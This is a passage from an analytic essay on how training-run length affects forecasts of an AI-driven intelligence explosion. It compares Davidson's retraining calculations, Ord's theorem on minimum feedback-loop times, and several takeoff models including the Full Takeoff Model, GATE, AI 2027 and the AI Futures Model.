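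| Period | Actual training added | Effective training added | Value of each new FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 0–60 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Days 60–100 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Days 100–200 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 21 |

By day 60 the algorithms are three or four times as efficient as at the start, but the AI workforce is only 60% more productive. In the comparison version, the workforce would have received the full efficiency gain. By day 200 the original run makes up less than 8% of the total and no longer slows progress much.

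Davidson's prose and table give different figures for how fast productivity grows. According to the prose, the system is more than 3 times as productive after 100 days and 100 times as productive after 200. The table implies 2.5 times and 13 times. The three equations with $r = 1.5$ give 2.6 and 13, with a hundredfold gain only at about day 285. The table is therefore almost certainly right, and the prose makes the explosion look much faster than it is in the model.

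The delay is also close to threefold when measured to finite levels of productivity rather than to infinity. In the same equations, the workforce becomes ten times as productive after about 185 days with retraining and 64 without, and a hundred times as productive after 285 days with retraining and 94 without.

### Threefold or 20%?

Davidson attributes the gap between this threefold delay and the 20% from the $N+1$ rule to different assumptions about the years before full automation. In the spreadsheet, automation arrives suddenly, so software progress is already ten times faster when the lab has just finished a run of the old length. The $N+1$ rule is based on automation arriving gradually while the lab shortens its runs. By the time progress is ten times faster, training is already short and slows the explosion less.

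The 30-day results support this explanation, but a twofold delay is still a long way from 20%. Solving the three equations for other starting lengths, with $N = 3$, shows more of the pattern. (They run slightly faster than Davidson's spreadsheet, probably because a spreadsheet has to move forward in steps.)

| Length of the first run | Months to the singularity | Compared with no retraining |
|---|---|---|
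| 7 months | 21 | 5.2 times |
| 100 days | 15 | 3.8 times |
| 30 days | 9 | 2.2 times |
| 10 days | 5.3 | 1.3 times |
| No retraining | 3.9 | – |

If training runs had shortened in proportion to the tenfold rise in speed, a 100-day run would have become a 10-day run. The explosion then takes about a third longer than without retraining. The $N+1$ rule also gives an increase of about a third for $N = 3$, because it replaces three doublings with four. Davidson's two calculations therefore agree on this test.

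Some of that agreement is luck, though. A system that starts with a 10-day run and then trains for another five months on half the chips ends up with about nine times its original compute, before counting any better algorithms. The extra compute helps offset the delay, and the comparison version has no equivalent. Once the original run is a negligible part of the total, the equations settle into a steady pattern in which the pace doubles every six software doublings. The corrected rule from the previous section, $N(1+p)$, also gives six when $p$ is 1, while the $N+1$ rule gives four.

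The choice of $p$ accounts for much of the remaining gap. When $p$ is low, a better AI workforce speeds up research only a little, so waiting for it delays the explosion less. Davidson's estimate that $N$ is about 5 uses $p = 0.3$ and $r = 2.5$. With those values, a first software doubling that takes a month, and a 100-day initial training run, continued training lengthens the explosion from about 8 months to between 13 and 14. This is a 70% delay, whereas Davidson's spreadsheet gives a threefold delay from the same sudden start.

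So the threefold figure assumes that the lab is doing long training runs when its research is automated, and that research speeds up in full proportion to the AI workforce. Frontier runs have lengthened recently, which makes the first assumption look more realistic than it did in March 2025. A lab that suddenly automated its research today might start from the top row of the table. The second assumption is hard to reconcile with a fixed supply of chips for experiments.

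### Starting each new model from scratch

The spreadsheet favors Davidson's simulated lab by assuming that it never has to start again from random weights, which is what "retraining" normally means. Some kinds of new algorithm can't simply be added to a trained network, so a real lab might have to start again at least sometimes.

Davidson mentions that Ege Erdil made a version in which the lab must train new models from scratch, but gives no results from it. Erdil forecast AI progress at Epoch AI before co-founding Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. According to the introduction to Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away*, Erdil doesn't think an intelligence explosion is plausible but expects AI to bring explosive economic growth.

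The equations above can at least give a rough estimate of the delay from restarting. Suppose that, in the $N = 3$ case, half the chips train new models one after another. The old model does all the research until its successor is ready, and engineers can add better algorithms to a run that is already under way. The new model takes 87 days to catch up with the old one and 129 days to become twice as productive, compared with 80 days if the lab had kept training the old one.

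The lab also has to decide when to stop each run. Stopping early gets a better model into research sooner, but the improvement is smaller. The best fixed policy is to stop each run when the new model is about three times as productive as the last. The first four runs then take 161, 109, 86 and 69 days, and the singularity comes after about 23 months, compared with 15 months with continued training and 4 months with no training.

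Losing the original 100 days of training explains only part of those eight extra months, because that training soon becomes negligible. The lasting delay comes from waiting for each run to finish. In Davidson's spreadsheet, every day of training improves the researchers that same day, so there is no generation time in Ord's sense. With separate models, the first generation takes more than five months, and during that time a system that isn't improving does all the research.

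This simulation still produces an intelligence explosion, because each training run is about 20% shorter than the one before. The explosion would be slower if engineers could not change the algorithms after a run starts, as with some changes in architecture.

### An explosion in under ten months

Davidson concludes that an SIE is unlikely to finish within ten months if training still takes about three months when the SIE begins. In the table of results, a lab starting from a 100-day run finishes within ten months only if $N$ is 2 or lower. With $p = 1$, this requires $r$ to be at least 2, which is the top of the range that Eth and Davidson considered likely. With $p = 0.3$, it is impossible because $N$ can't fall below 3.3, whatever the value of $r$.

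Davidson considers an explosion in under ten months much more plausible if training runs have already shortened to a month or less. The 30-day results support this only for fairly strong acceleration. The explosion takes ten months at $N = 3$ and 16 months at $N = 4.3$, the case closest to Davidson's median. Without retraining, the $N = 4.3$ explosion would take eight months, which the $N+1$ rule would lengthen to just under ten. Whether an explosion near the median takes under ten months therefore depends on which of Davidson's two calculations one trusts.

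It depends even more on how fast progress is when the explosion begins. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, use a simple formula for an explosion with no training delay. In the notation used here, its length is

$$\frac{N \times D}{\ln 2} \approx 1.44 \times N \times D$$

where $D$ is the doubling time of software at the start. For the four cases in Davidson's spreadsheet this gives 8.7, 5.2, 3.2 and 1.1 months, close to the published figures. But the values that Li and colleagues themselves use as an illustration put $N$ at about 2.6 and $D$ at 4.5 months, and the explosion then takes 17 months even if training is instant. At that starting speed, $N$ would have to be about 1.5 for it to finish within ten. Davidson's conclusion is therefore safer than the spreadsheet alone suggests if full automation brings much less than a tenfold speed-up. If it brings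 more, the limit could fail.

The spreadsheet leaves out gains from post-training and from running models more efficiently. Davidson also says that if these gains are large, a very fast explosion might not require retraining from scratch.

The ten months also refer to the whole explosion, up to the singularity, and most of what people worry about would happen earlier. With $N = 3$ and a 100-day initial run, the AI workforce becomes a hundred times as productive as at the start after a little over nine months, more than five months before the singularity. If the initial run takes seven months, this takes about thirteen months.

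## What happens if training time has a minimum

In the explosions calculated so far, capability can reach infinity only because training runs become arbitrarily short or training improves the AI researchers continuously. In August 2026 Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, worked out that if neither is possible, capability could still grow faster than any exponential but could not reach infinity by a fixed date.

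### Why continuous equations hide the loop

Most mathematical models of an SIE make the speed of progress depend on current capability. In general form,

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = f(A)$$

where $A$ is capability and $f(A)$ is how fast it rises at that level. The standard growth model is the case where $f$ is a power of $A$. An equation like this feeds every improvement back the instant it appears, like a bank that compounds interest continuously. Between any two moments, however close together, progress has gone round the loop infinitely many times.

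Treating stepwise growth as continuous is sometimes harmless. Ord gives the example of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. The volume rises in steps because the sound has to travel back to the microphone before the speaker can amplify it again. At a distance of 30 metres, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, so a continuous curve describes the squeal well enough. But the steps in AI research can last months or years.

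In the power-law version of the equation, growth that is faster than exponential always ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of a power law. A small gain $dA$ takes a time $dA/f(A)$, so the whole climb to infinity takes

$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

This is finite when $f(A)$ is $A^{1.01}$ but infinite when it is $A\log A$. In the second case capability grows doubly exponentially (its logarithm grows exponentially) but stays finite at every date. That could happen if $A$ counted AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number, because they learned a little from each other's work. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this form because it avoids infinity. But it is a narrow case, and Ord notes that any duplication of work or scarcity of ideas could easily push growth out of it. Once each loop takes a minimum amount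 of time, the range of cases between exponential growth and a singularity becomes much wider.

### Capability loop by loop

Ord replaces the continuous equation with three quantities:

- $A_n$ is capability after $n$ times round the loop.
- $T_n$ is the generation time of the $n$th loop, meaning how long that loop takes.
- $t_n$ is the calendar time at which the $n$th loop ends.

Calendar time is the sum of the generation times:

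$$t_n = T_1 + T_2 + \dots + T_n$$

Capability stays at $A_n$ until the next loop ends, so its graph is a staircase. The height of each step is the gain from one loop, and the width is the generation time. A continuous curve has only a slope, and a steeper slope could mean either taller steps or narrower ones.

The central theorem is that capability reaches a finite-time singularity if and only if the generation times have a finite sum *and* $A_n$ grows without bound.

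If the generation times have no finite sum, only finitely many loops fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability on that date is finite. If the sum is finite but $A_n$ never passes some ceiling, infinitely many loops finish by a finite date, but capability stays below the ceiling. If the sum is finite and $A_n$ has no ceiling, then for any level of capability, some loop takes $A_n$ past it, and that loop ends before the date set by the sum of all the generation times. Capability therefore passes every finite level before that date, which is the definition of a singularity.

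Exceeding one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. Three sequences of generation times show where the border lies. The table gives the time taken in months.

| Loops completed | $T_n = 1$ | $T_n = 1/n$ | $T_n = 1/2^n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | just under 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 14.4 | just under 1 |
| All of them | no limit | no limit | 1 |

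A singularity is impossible with a constant generation time, and also in the middle column. There the total time grows without limit, as it did for the earlier series of $2/n$-month runs, though it takes 12,367 loops to pass ten months and about 272 million to pass twenty. In the last column, each loop takes half as long as the one before (a case of the geometric series in $k$), so infinitely many loops finish within a month. If each loop adds the same fixed amount to capability, there is a singularity.

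The roboticist Hans Moravec had found the same boundary between models with and without a singularity when modeling improvements in computer hardware. If the speed of generation $n$ is proportional to $n$, generation times shrink like $1/n$ and there is no singularity, but if speed is proportional to $n^2$, there is one. According to *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020), Moravec considered the assumptions that lead to a singularity too optimistic.

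### Squaring capability every three months

Suppose each new model squares the capability of the last, and a loop always takes three months. Starting from 2, capability goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in the first year. After ten loops, or two and a half years, it is about $10^{308}$. Capability is still finite at every date, because only a finite number of loops can finish by then and squaring a finite number gives a finite number.

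The doubling time of capability gives a misleading picture here. Ord defines it for a single loop as the generation time divided by the number of doublings in that loop:

$$D_n = \frac{T_n}{\log_2(A_n/A_{n-1})}$$

In the squaring example, the first loop contains one doubling, the second two, the third four and the tenth 512. The doubling time therefore falls from three months to six weeks, then to about three weeks, and reaches about four hours in the tenth loop. Each loop still takes three months, because the second contains two doublings of six weeks each, the third contains four of about three weeks each, and so on. The total time therefore grows without limit, unlike in Solomonoff's series, where each doubling takes half as long as the one before and the total stays finite.

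Growth with a shrinking doubling time is therefore faster than exponential, but it doesn't necessarily lead to a singularity. This affects forecasts because Davidson and Houlden's simulation tracks only doubling times, so it can't represent a minimum training time.

One might object that real research doesn't come in steps, because a lab can keep improving its software while the next model trains. Ord covers this case with a delayed equation, in which the current rate of progress depends on capability $T$ months ago:

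$$\frac{dA}{dt} = f\big(A(t-T)\big)$$

For the next $T$ months, the rate of progress depends only on capability levels the AI has already reached. Those levels are finite, so the gain over the $T$ months is finite too, and the same holds for every later stretch of $T$ months. With a fixed delay, overlapping research and training can greatly speed up progress but can't produce a singularity.

### The phases of an explosion with a floor

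Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. The loops that improve AI range from decades for developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines, to months for improving pretraining, to seconds for improving scaffolds (the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions). The shortest loops improve only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, and he expects their gains to level off if nothing else improves. AI might substantially shorten any of the longer loops, but each would probably still take some minimum time.

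If no loop can take less than a month, then at most twelve fit into a year, and the theorem rules out a singularity. Growth is then linear if each loop adds a fixed amount and exponential if each adds a fixed percentage. Exponential growth can still be very fast. For example, if each model has ten times the effective compute of the last and arrives a month later, effective compute doubles every nine days.

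Ord finds the fixed percentage quite plausible, and describes an explosion that passes through four phases:

1. Human researchers drive exponential progress at something like the historical pace.
2. AI takes over more of the research and generation times fall, so the growth rate climbs. Growth in this phase is faster than exponential.
3. Generation times reach their floor. Fully automated research continues at a much faster but steady exponential rate.
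4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The ceiling could be a limit on intelligence itself, but it could also be much lower. Ord mentions limits on how well neural networks can perform with a given amount of computation, and gaps in the training data that more computation can't fill. The systems' growing complexity could also slow progress before they come near any optimum.

AI development in late 2026 resembles the beginning of the second phase only in that AI systems are doing a rapidly growing share of the research. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Even if that 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35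 times as fast. The training part of the loop, as noted earlier, has also been getting longer.

### Would growth at the floor be exponential?

The steady third phase depends on each loop adding the same percentage, and the standard growth model agrees only if $r$ is 1. To see why, suppose that training runs have a fixed length and the lab starts each one as soon as the last ends. While one model does the research, the AI workforce doesn't improve. In the equations from the first section, $S^{\beta}$ then rises in a straight line, by an amount proportional to the workforce raised to the power $p$. Each model comes from the methods available when its run began, so

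$$S_{n+1}^{\,\beta} = S_n^{\,\beta} + c\,S_{n-1}^{\,p}$$

where $S_n$ is the level of software at the end of the $n$th run and $c$ is a constant that grows with the length of a run. If $r = p/\beta$ equals 1, this equation settles into equal percentage gains. If $r$ is above 1, the last term comes to dominate, and every two runs raise software to roughly the power $r$. With $r = 2$, that is the squaring example at half the speed.

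So the conditions that make progress accelerate without a training delay also make it accelerate with a constant delay, and growth stays faster than exponential after training time reaches its minimum. Progress stops accelerating when $r$ falls to 1 as software nears its ceiling. On this model, the third phase might be only a brief transition between acceleration and plateau, unless $r$ stays near 1 for a long time. This is compatible with Ord's theorem. Ord describes growth that is faster than exponential but not singular as the default for a loop with a minimum length, and acknowledges that other patterns of gain per loop are possible.

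### What a floor changes before infinity

Leading proponents of an intelligence explosion had not predicted infinite growth. In a note for Forethought, Davidson writes that in reality AI would reach some other limit before the singularity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an equation with a singularity at 18 months in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* points out that Bostrom also noted that intelligence can't be infinite and offered the equations only as illustrations. Yudkowsky, in a passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, also said he did not mean that growth literally goes to infinity in finite time.

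If the forecast never included the infinity, removing it matters only if that also changes the path over the range that real AI might cover. Two examples that Ord chose to show how sharp the theorem is also show how little it reveals about that range. In the first, the generation times are $1/n$ months and each loop multiplies capability by $2^A$, but there is no singularity. In the second, the generation times are $1/n^{1.01}$ months and the $n$th loop adds only $1/n$ to capability, but there is a singularity after about 100 months. If both start at a capability of 1, the process without the singularity passes $10^{600}$ after four loops, in just over two months, while the one with the singularity takes more than five years to reach 100.

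A more realistic comparison uses the equation for back-to-back training runs, with software doubling in the first month and $p = 0.3$ as before. The next table shows how many months software takes to improve a trillionfold. Forethought estimates that training efficiency could improve by roughly that much (12 orders of magnitude, with large uncertainty), although training efficiency isn't measured in quite the same unit as software in the growth model.

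| Length of every training run | $r = 2.5$ | $r = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| No training needed | 8 | 20 |
| 1 month | 14 | 30 |
| 3 months | 22 | 43 |
| 7 months | 34 | 64 |

The table assumes that training runs never get shorter, which is the strictest form of minimum. With three-month runs, covering the whole range takes two to three times as long, a serious delay comparable to the one in Davidson's spreadsheet. But at $r = 2.5$ it still takes less than two years. A lab that started with three-month runs and shortened them to one month would fall between the second and third rows.

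These times are probably too short, because the calculation holds $r$ constant, but $r$ would fall as software approached its limits. The growth model may also fail for software gains as large as those the calculation produces within a single training run. With $r = 2.5$ and three-month runs, software improves almost 900-fold during the seventh run, while the same AI model does all the research. Nothing in the history of AI research resembles that. With $r = 1.2$ and three-month runs, the largest gain in a single run is about 15-fold, which is easier to believe.

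A minimum training time most affects forecasts of very short explosions. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so ten years of progress at that rate is a ten-billion-fold increase. Davidson and Houlden's retraining variant gives a 14% chance of that much progress within four months. If training took at least a month, only four new models could arrive in that time, and if all the progress had to come through new models, each would need over 300 times the effective compute of the last. With twelve models over a year, each would need less than seven times the effective compute of the last. A one-month minimum therefore makes the four-month outcome look very unlikely but affects the one-year outcome much less.

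A minimum training time also limits how fast AI progress can become. Forethought suggests that progress could conceivably become 100 times as fast as it has been, with effective compute doubling every day or so. At first, that pace would rely on post-training improvements that developers can make and test within a day. Once those run into diminishing returns, the time needed to train new models becomes the limit. If training runs took a month, doubling every day would require each model to have about a billion times the effective compute of the last.

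Ord says plainly that a minimum training time would not make an explosion safe. Even if AI only made research ten times faster, with no acceleration after that initial jump, each year would bring a decade of progress. Companies and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance, and fewer chances to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems before much stronger ones arrived. Safety research might also speed up less than capabilities research.

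In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2026, Ord said that it makes a big difference whether an exponential doubles every week or every decade, and that theoretical analysis is often little help in predicting which it will be. He thinks an intelligence explosion is credible but unlikely, mainly for a reason unrelated to training time: AI research may still need major breakthroughs that AI can't supply.

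### Measuring the length of the loop

Early growth rates alone can't show which kind of growth is under way. Ord imagines a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Under the standard growth model, this looks like the approach to a singularity. But if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability follows roughly $e^{0.05t^2}$, with $t$ in months, which passes a trillion times its starting level in just under two years but never becomes infinite. Whether a singularity lies ahead depends on the entire future course of the loop, so no measurement over a limited period can confirm it or rule it out.

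Choosing a measure is also difficult. Progress that is exponential on one scale is a straight line on a logarithmic one, and it is often unclear which scale is more natural. The condition for a singularity is the same on both, since a quantity grows without bound exactly when its logarithm does. But some measures can become infinite without anything dramatic happening. The evaluation group METR measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete by how long those tasks take a person. Ord argues that an infinite score would mean only that a system had become perfectly reliable at tasks of that kind, and that it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

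Generation time is easier to define and harder to misread. Ord suggests that governments could require frontier labs to report their current generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is post-training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. A steady fall would be a warning that one of the two conditions for a singularity was closer to being met, while a stable figure would show that the loop still had a minimum generation time.

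Reporting only the length of a training run would not be enough, because the methods behind the model doing the research can be up to two runs old. A useful report would say when the lab fixed a model's training methods and when that model began to work on its successor. It would also need to estimate how much better each model was than the last at AI research. The theorem doesn't depend on the size of the gains as long as they add up without limit, but over a finite range, larger gains in each generation can make up for a loop that has stopped getting shorter.

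## How other takeoff forecasts treat the training delay

Davidson's 2025 note focuses on retraining, and Ord's theorem concerns the length of the feedback loop. Most forecasts of AI takeoff are broader and estimate how long it would take to get from AI that can do a substantial share of human work to AI that can do all of it, or from there to superintelligence. Each needs a rule for how better software makes an AI system more capable, and the rule usually leaves out the months a training run takes.

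### The Full Takeoff Model

Two years before the note on retraining, Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, presented a simulation of AI research and the wider economy called the Full Takeoff Model. It estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. The second milestone roughly marks the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Unlike an SIE, the scenario includes better chips and growing budgets, so the effective compute of the largest training run has three factors:

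$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software} \times \text{computation per dollar} \times \text{dollars spent}$$

At each timestep, the simulation multiplies the three factors to get effective compute, then calculates which tasks an AI trained with that much could do. AI then takes over those tasks, including tasks in software and chip research, and all three factors grow faster. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical summary, the output of one timestep determines the compute and automation available in the next. This puts a small gap between a discovery and its effect, but the gap comes from simulating growth in steps and would shrink with shorter steps.

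The model in Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* tracks the existing stock of chips separately from new production, because developers have to manufacture a new chip design before they can use it. Users can add a further lag between design and manufacture. Software improvements, by contrast, can be "rolled out immediately over all existing compute." That is reasonable for improvements that let the same hardware run more copies of an AI. But in the model, better software also makes AI capable of new tasks by raising the effective compute of the largest training run, and developers usually have to carry out that run before AI gains the new abilities.

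Davidson's model has no separate variable for the length of a training run. It gives the largest run a share of the computation that the world's chips can do in a year, and Davidson expected this share to reach about 10%. That could mean using 40% of the chips for three months or 10% of them for the whole year. In both cases, the simulated AI would reach the same capability at the same time.

Davidson lists the missing lags among the model's limitations and adjusts the final estimates by hand, making takeoff about 30% longer in general. Besides training time, this adjustment covers delays in putting AI to work on AI research, moving people to new tasks, and doing chores such as gathering data. A separate adjustment adds about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff in under a year, in case capabilities jump suddenly. The two adjustments nearly cancel at the median, which moves from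 2.9 years to 3, but the 90th percentile rises from 12.5 years to 20.

Training time probably matters little for the question the model was built to answer. A delay postpones both the 20% and 100% milestones, so the time between them grows only because AI starts helping with research later. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, takeoff lasts about 12 years without help from AI and about 5 with it. Suppose progress starts at the 12-year pace and speeds up exponentially as capability rises, enough to finish in 5 years without a delay. If every AI system reflects the state of research three months earlier, takeoff lasts about five and a half years, and with a seven-month delay, about six.

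A year before full automation, the median results already have software doubling in less than two and a half months, and Davidson expects the first doubling after AGI to take a month or less. A three-month training run would then span several doublings. Davidson names the need to rerun "multi-month long AI training runs" as a possible bottleneck at this stage, but still expects superintelligence within a year of AGI. The later note on retraining estimated the delays from this bottleneck, which ranged from 20% to threefold.

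In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an unnamed reviewer raises a more basic objection to the missing lags, which is that a delay with a positive minimum rules out a singularity. This is also the conclusion of Ord's theorem. The reviewer was referring to the time organisations need to rearrange their work, but the argument applies equally to training.

Davidson partly allowed for such delays in how he defined the milestones. He counts AI as able to "readily" perform a task only if organisations could adopt it within a year, which narrows the capability gap between 20% and 100% automation. The reviewer doubted that this was a good substitute for an explicit delay, because the two can produce completely different dynamics. Narrowing the gap leaves the feedback instantaneous, so it can't show whether the feedback loop has a minimum length.

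### GATE

Epoch AI, which had programmed Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, released its own model, *GATE*, in March 2025. *GATE* simulates the economic effects of AI automation and, like Davidson's model, makes AI development depend on effective compute. More effective compute allows AI to automate more tasks, and the resulting growth pays for more compute.

The main friction in *GATE*'s summary is adjustment costs, a standard device in economics that makes it expensive to expand capital quickly. A company that tries to double its data centres in a year pays more for each one than a company that takes five years. These costs slow a takeoff that depends on building more hardware, but they have much less bearing on an SIE. They also can't represent training time, since a lab that already owns all the chips it wants still has to wait for its training run to finish.

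### AI 2027: dividing research time by a speed-up

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a company whose AI systems automate its research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives the estimates behind that part of the scenario. Kokotajlo and Lifland start with a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as the best human, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. For each later milestone, they estimate how long human researchers would need to reach it without AI help or more training compute. They also estimate how much AI would speed up algorithmic progress at each milestone. A simulation then raises the speed-up gradually between milestones and calculates the calendar time.

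The first four columns of the table come from their forecast, and the fourth shows the time between their median dates. The last column shows how long a three-month training run would take after the same division.

| Step | Human-only time | Speed-up, start to end | Calendar time | Three-month run at the starting speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4 months | 18 days |
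| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 4 months | 4 days |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 5 months | 9 hours |

(The four years in the first row leave out a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher.)

The human-only time runs from one working AI system to the next, so it includes at least one training run unless the next system needs no new training. Dividing this time by the speed-up also divides the length of the training run. But the speed-up measures algorithmic progress. A speed-up of 25 means that a week of research with AI achieves as much as 25 weeks without it, not that the chips calculate 25 times faster.

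Better algorithms could shorten the run by reducing the computation it needs, but the forecast already relies on those gains to make the AI more capable. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 30% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would take more compute to train than the superhuman coder did, unless algorithms improved. In that case, efficiency gains would first have to bring the training within the available compute, and only the remaining gains could shorten it.

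The speed-ups allow for some bottlenecks. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would make writing code about 100 times faster but algorithmic progress only 5 times faster, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. A low enough speed-up could also account for the wait for a full training run, but the later speed-ups look too high for that. If each step needed one three-month run that could not be shortened or overlap with the research, the median time from superhuman coder to superintelligence would grow from 13 months to nearly two years, or to more than two and a half years with seven-month runs.

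Those assumptions are pessimistic, since a lab has good reason to shorten its training runs when research is moving that fast, but they show how much the forecast's speed depends on training time. The forecast's median dates leave only four or five months for each step, barely longer than one three-month run.

Kokotajlo and Lifland come closest to answering this when they explain why they focus on software. Improved algorithms, they write, can be "almost immediately applied to train better AIs," whereas new chip designs take a long time to produce at scale. A lab can start a run with a new algorithm almost immediately, but the better AI arrives only after enough training. Their description of a typical month at an AI company suggests a fuller answer. Most of the company's compute goes into a large training run already under way, while small teams test ideas on the rest, and the best ideas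 eventually become part of the large run. If engineers can add an improvement midway, they don't have to wait for the next run to use it.

In the story's chapter "Agent-2 Never Finishes Learning," the company updates its model continually, so there is no finished version to wait for. Whether this would work depends on how many improvements a lab can carry into an already trained network. Even if it could carry over all of them, training would still take time. The lab in Davidson's spreadsheet model also never stops training, and it still faces a roughly threefold delay.

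The story therefore contains a way to reduce the delay, but the division in the numerical forecast would give the same dates even if the company trained every new model from scratch.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland announced a revised forecast, the AI Futures Model. It models one continuous process in which AI first automates coding and then acquires "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments and learning from their results), instead of relying on separate guesses about how long humans would need between milestones. As in the Full Takeoff Model, progress depends on effective compute. More effective compute improves AI's coding ability and taste, which speed up research and further raise software efficiency.

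If a takeoff forecast defines effective compute as today's training compute times today's software efficiency, it counts a new pretraining method in full as soon as researchers find it. The resulting error is small at the current pace of progress and largest during a fast takeoff, which is what the forecast is meant to describe. If a lab trains models back to back for three months each, the model in use relies on methods that are three to six months old. If training efficiency doubles every seven and a half months, as Epoch AI estimates it now does, the lab's latest methods are 1.3 to 1.7 times as efficient as the ones used to train that model. If efficiency doubled every month, they would be 8 to 64 times as efficient.

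Training compute is also hard to count, because labs spend it in bursts. A lab might use a large part of its chips for a few months to train its next main model and then use them for something else. One proposal that came up in discussion of how to count such spending averages it over the year:

$$\text{training budget} = \text{all chips} \times \text{share used for the run} \times \text{fraction of the year the run lasts}$$

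For example, a lab with a million chips that spends three months of the year training on 40% of them has an average training budget of 100,000 chips. This average gives the right total computation for the year but doesn't show when the training happens. Another lab could train on 100,000 chips all year and have the same average budget, but if both started in January, its model would arrive nine months later. The first lab could have spent those months using its model for research.

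The formula also overstates the value of longer runs, because doubling the length of a run doubles the budget with no penalty for using older methods. According to the same discussion, the software efficiency that matters is probably the efficiency at the start of the run. If so, a developer would have to choose the length of the run, the number of chips for it and the compute left for experiments together, and each choice would affect software efficiency at the start of the next run.

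A simple correction would multiply training compute by the software efficiency of a few months earlier. This would turn the feedback into the kind of delayed loop that Ord analysed, which can't reach a singularity if the delay is fixed. If the delay shrank as research sped up, the result would depend on how quickly it shrank, and the forecast would have to model how labs shorten their training runs.

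A delay would matter most in the model's fastest takeoffs. These usually involve what its creators call a taste-only singularity, in which better research taste alone makes each doubling of capability faster than the last. An AI's taste depends largely on how it was trained, although better tools and instructions may help. Even if a lab's methods improved every week, it would still choose its experiments with the taste of the last AI it had trained.

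With Lifland's parameters, the AI Futures Model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence follows within one year of full coding automation and a 43% chance within three years. Only four three-month training runs fit into one year, compared with twelve in three years, so a realistic training delay would probably reduce the one-year figure by a larger proportion. Lifland's own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because AI could also speed up chip development and production, and labs could turn to research that needs less compute.

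### The forecasts compared

| Forecast | Treatment of delay | Consequence for speed |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's Full Takeoff Model | Recalculates the largest training run at every timestep; lists training and deployment lags as limitations | Takeoff about 30% longer after a manual adjustment for several frictions together |
| *GATE* | Includes adjustment costs, which limit how fast investment can grow | Slower expansion of hardware, which is separate from training time |
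| *AI 2027*, numerical forecast by Kokotajlo and Lifland | Divides all human-only time, including any training, by the research speed-up | 13 months from superhuman coder to superintelligence; nearly two years if each step needs a separate three-month run |
| *AI 2027*, story | Training never stops, and the company updates its model continually | Nine months from superhuman coder to superintelligence |
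| AI Futures Model | Combines training compute and software efficiency into effective compute | Little distortion at today's pace; probably too fast in takeoffs of a year or less |

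## Whether efficiency gains can really shorten a training run

The argument that training runs can keep getting shorter assumes that doubling training efficiency can halve the length of a run. This requires the better software to train an equally capable model with half the computation, and half the computation to take half the time. Either assumption could be wrong, and there is now evidence on both.

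### Cheaper at the same capability, or only better at scale

If a new training method reaches every level of capability with half the computation the old one needed, small and large runs benefit equally, and a lab can use the gain to shorten a run. Other methods help small runs very little and large runs a lot, so their measured value depends on how much computation labs are using at the time of measurement.

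In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated which kind of gain has driven progress in language models. An earlier statistical study had estimated that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer (the network design behind almost all current language models), swapped its components for older ones, and measured how much more computation it needed to predict text equally well. Most swaps less than doubled the computation needed. Together, the newer components and the switch to transformers from an older design, the LSTM, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for other innovations, including better data, raises the total to about 76 times, still far below 22,000.

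Most of the missing progress appeared when they trained both designs at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. Extrapolating, they put the advantage at about 77-fold for the computation typical of 2017 and 352-fold for that of 2023, even though the second figure is for an early form of the transformer. A better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more in large runs, contributed a further factor of 3.7. Of the 3,360-fold gain they could explain by 2023, these two changes account for 88% on a logarithmic scale. The gains that don't depend on scale contributed only about 2.6-fold in eleven years.

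Scale-dependent gains can still shorten a run. If a new design needs a hundredth of the computation to match a lab's current model, the run is shorter even if the design would barely help a much smaller model. But the rate of progress is harder to sustain. Part of the transformer's growing advantage came from labs training larger models, without any new invention. In an SIE, runs get shorter on a fixed stock of chips, so that source of progress disappears.

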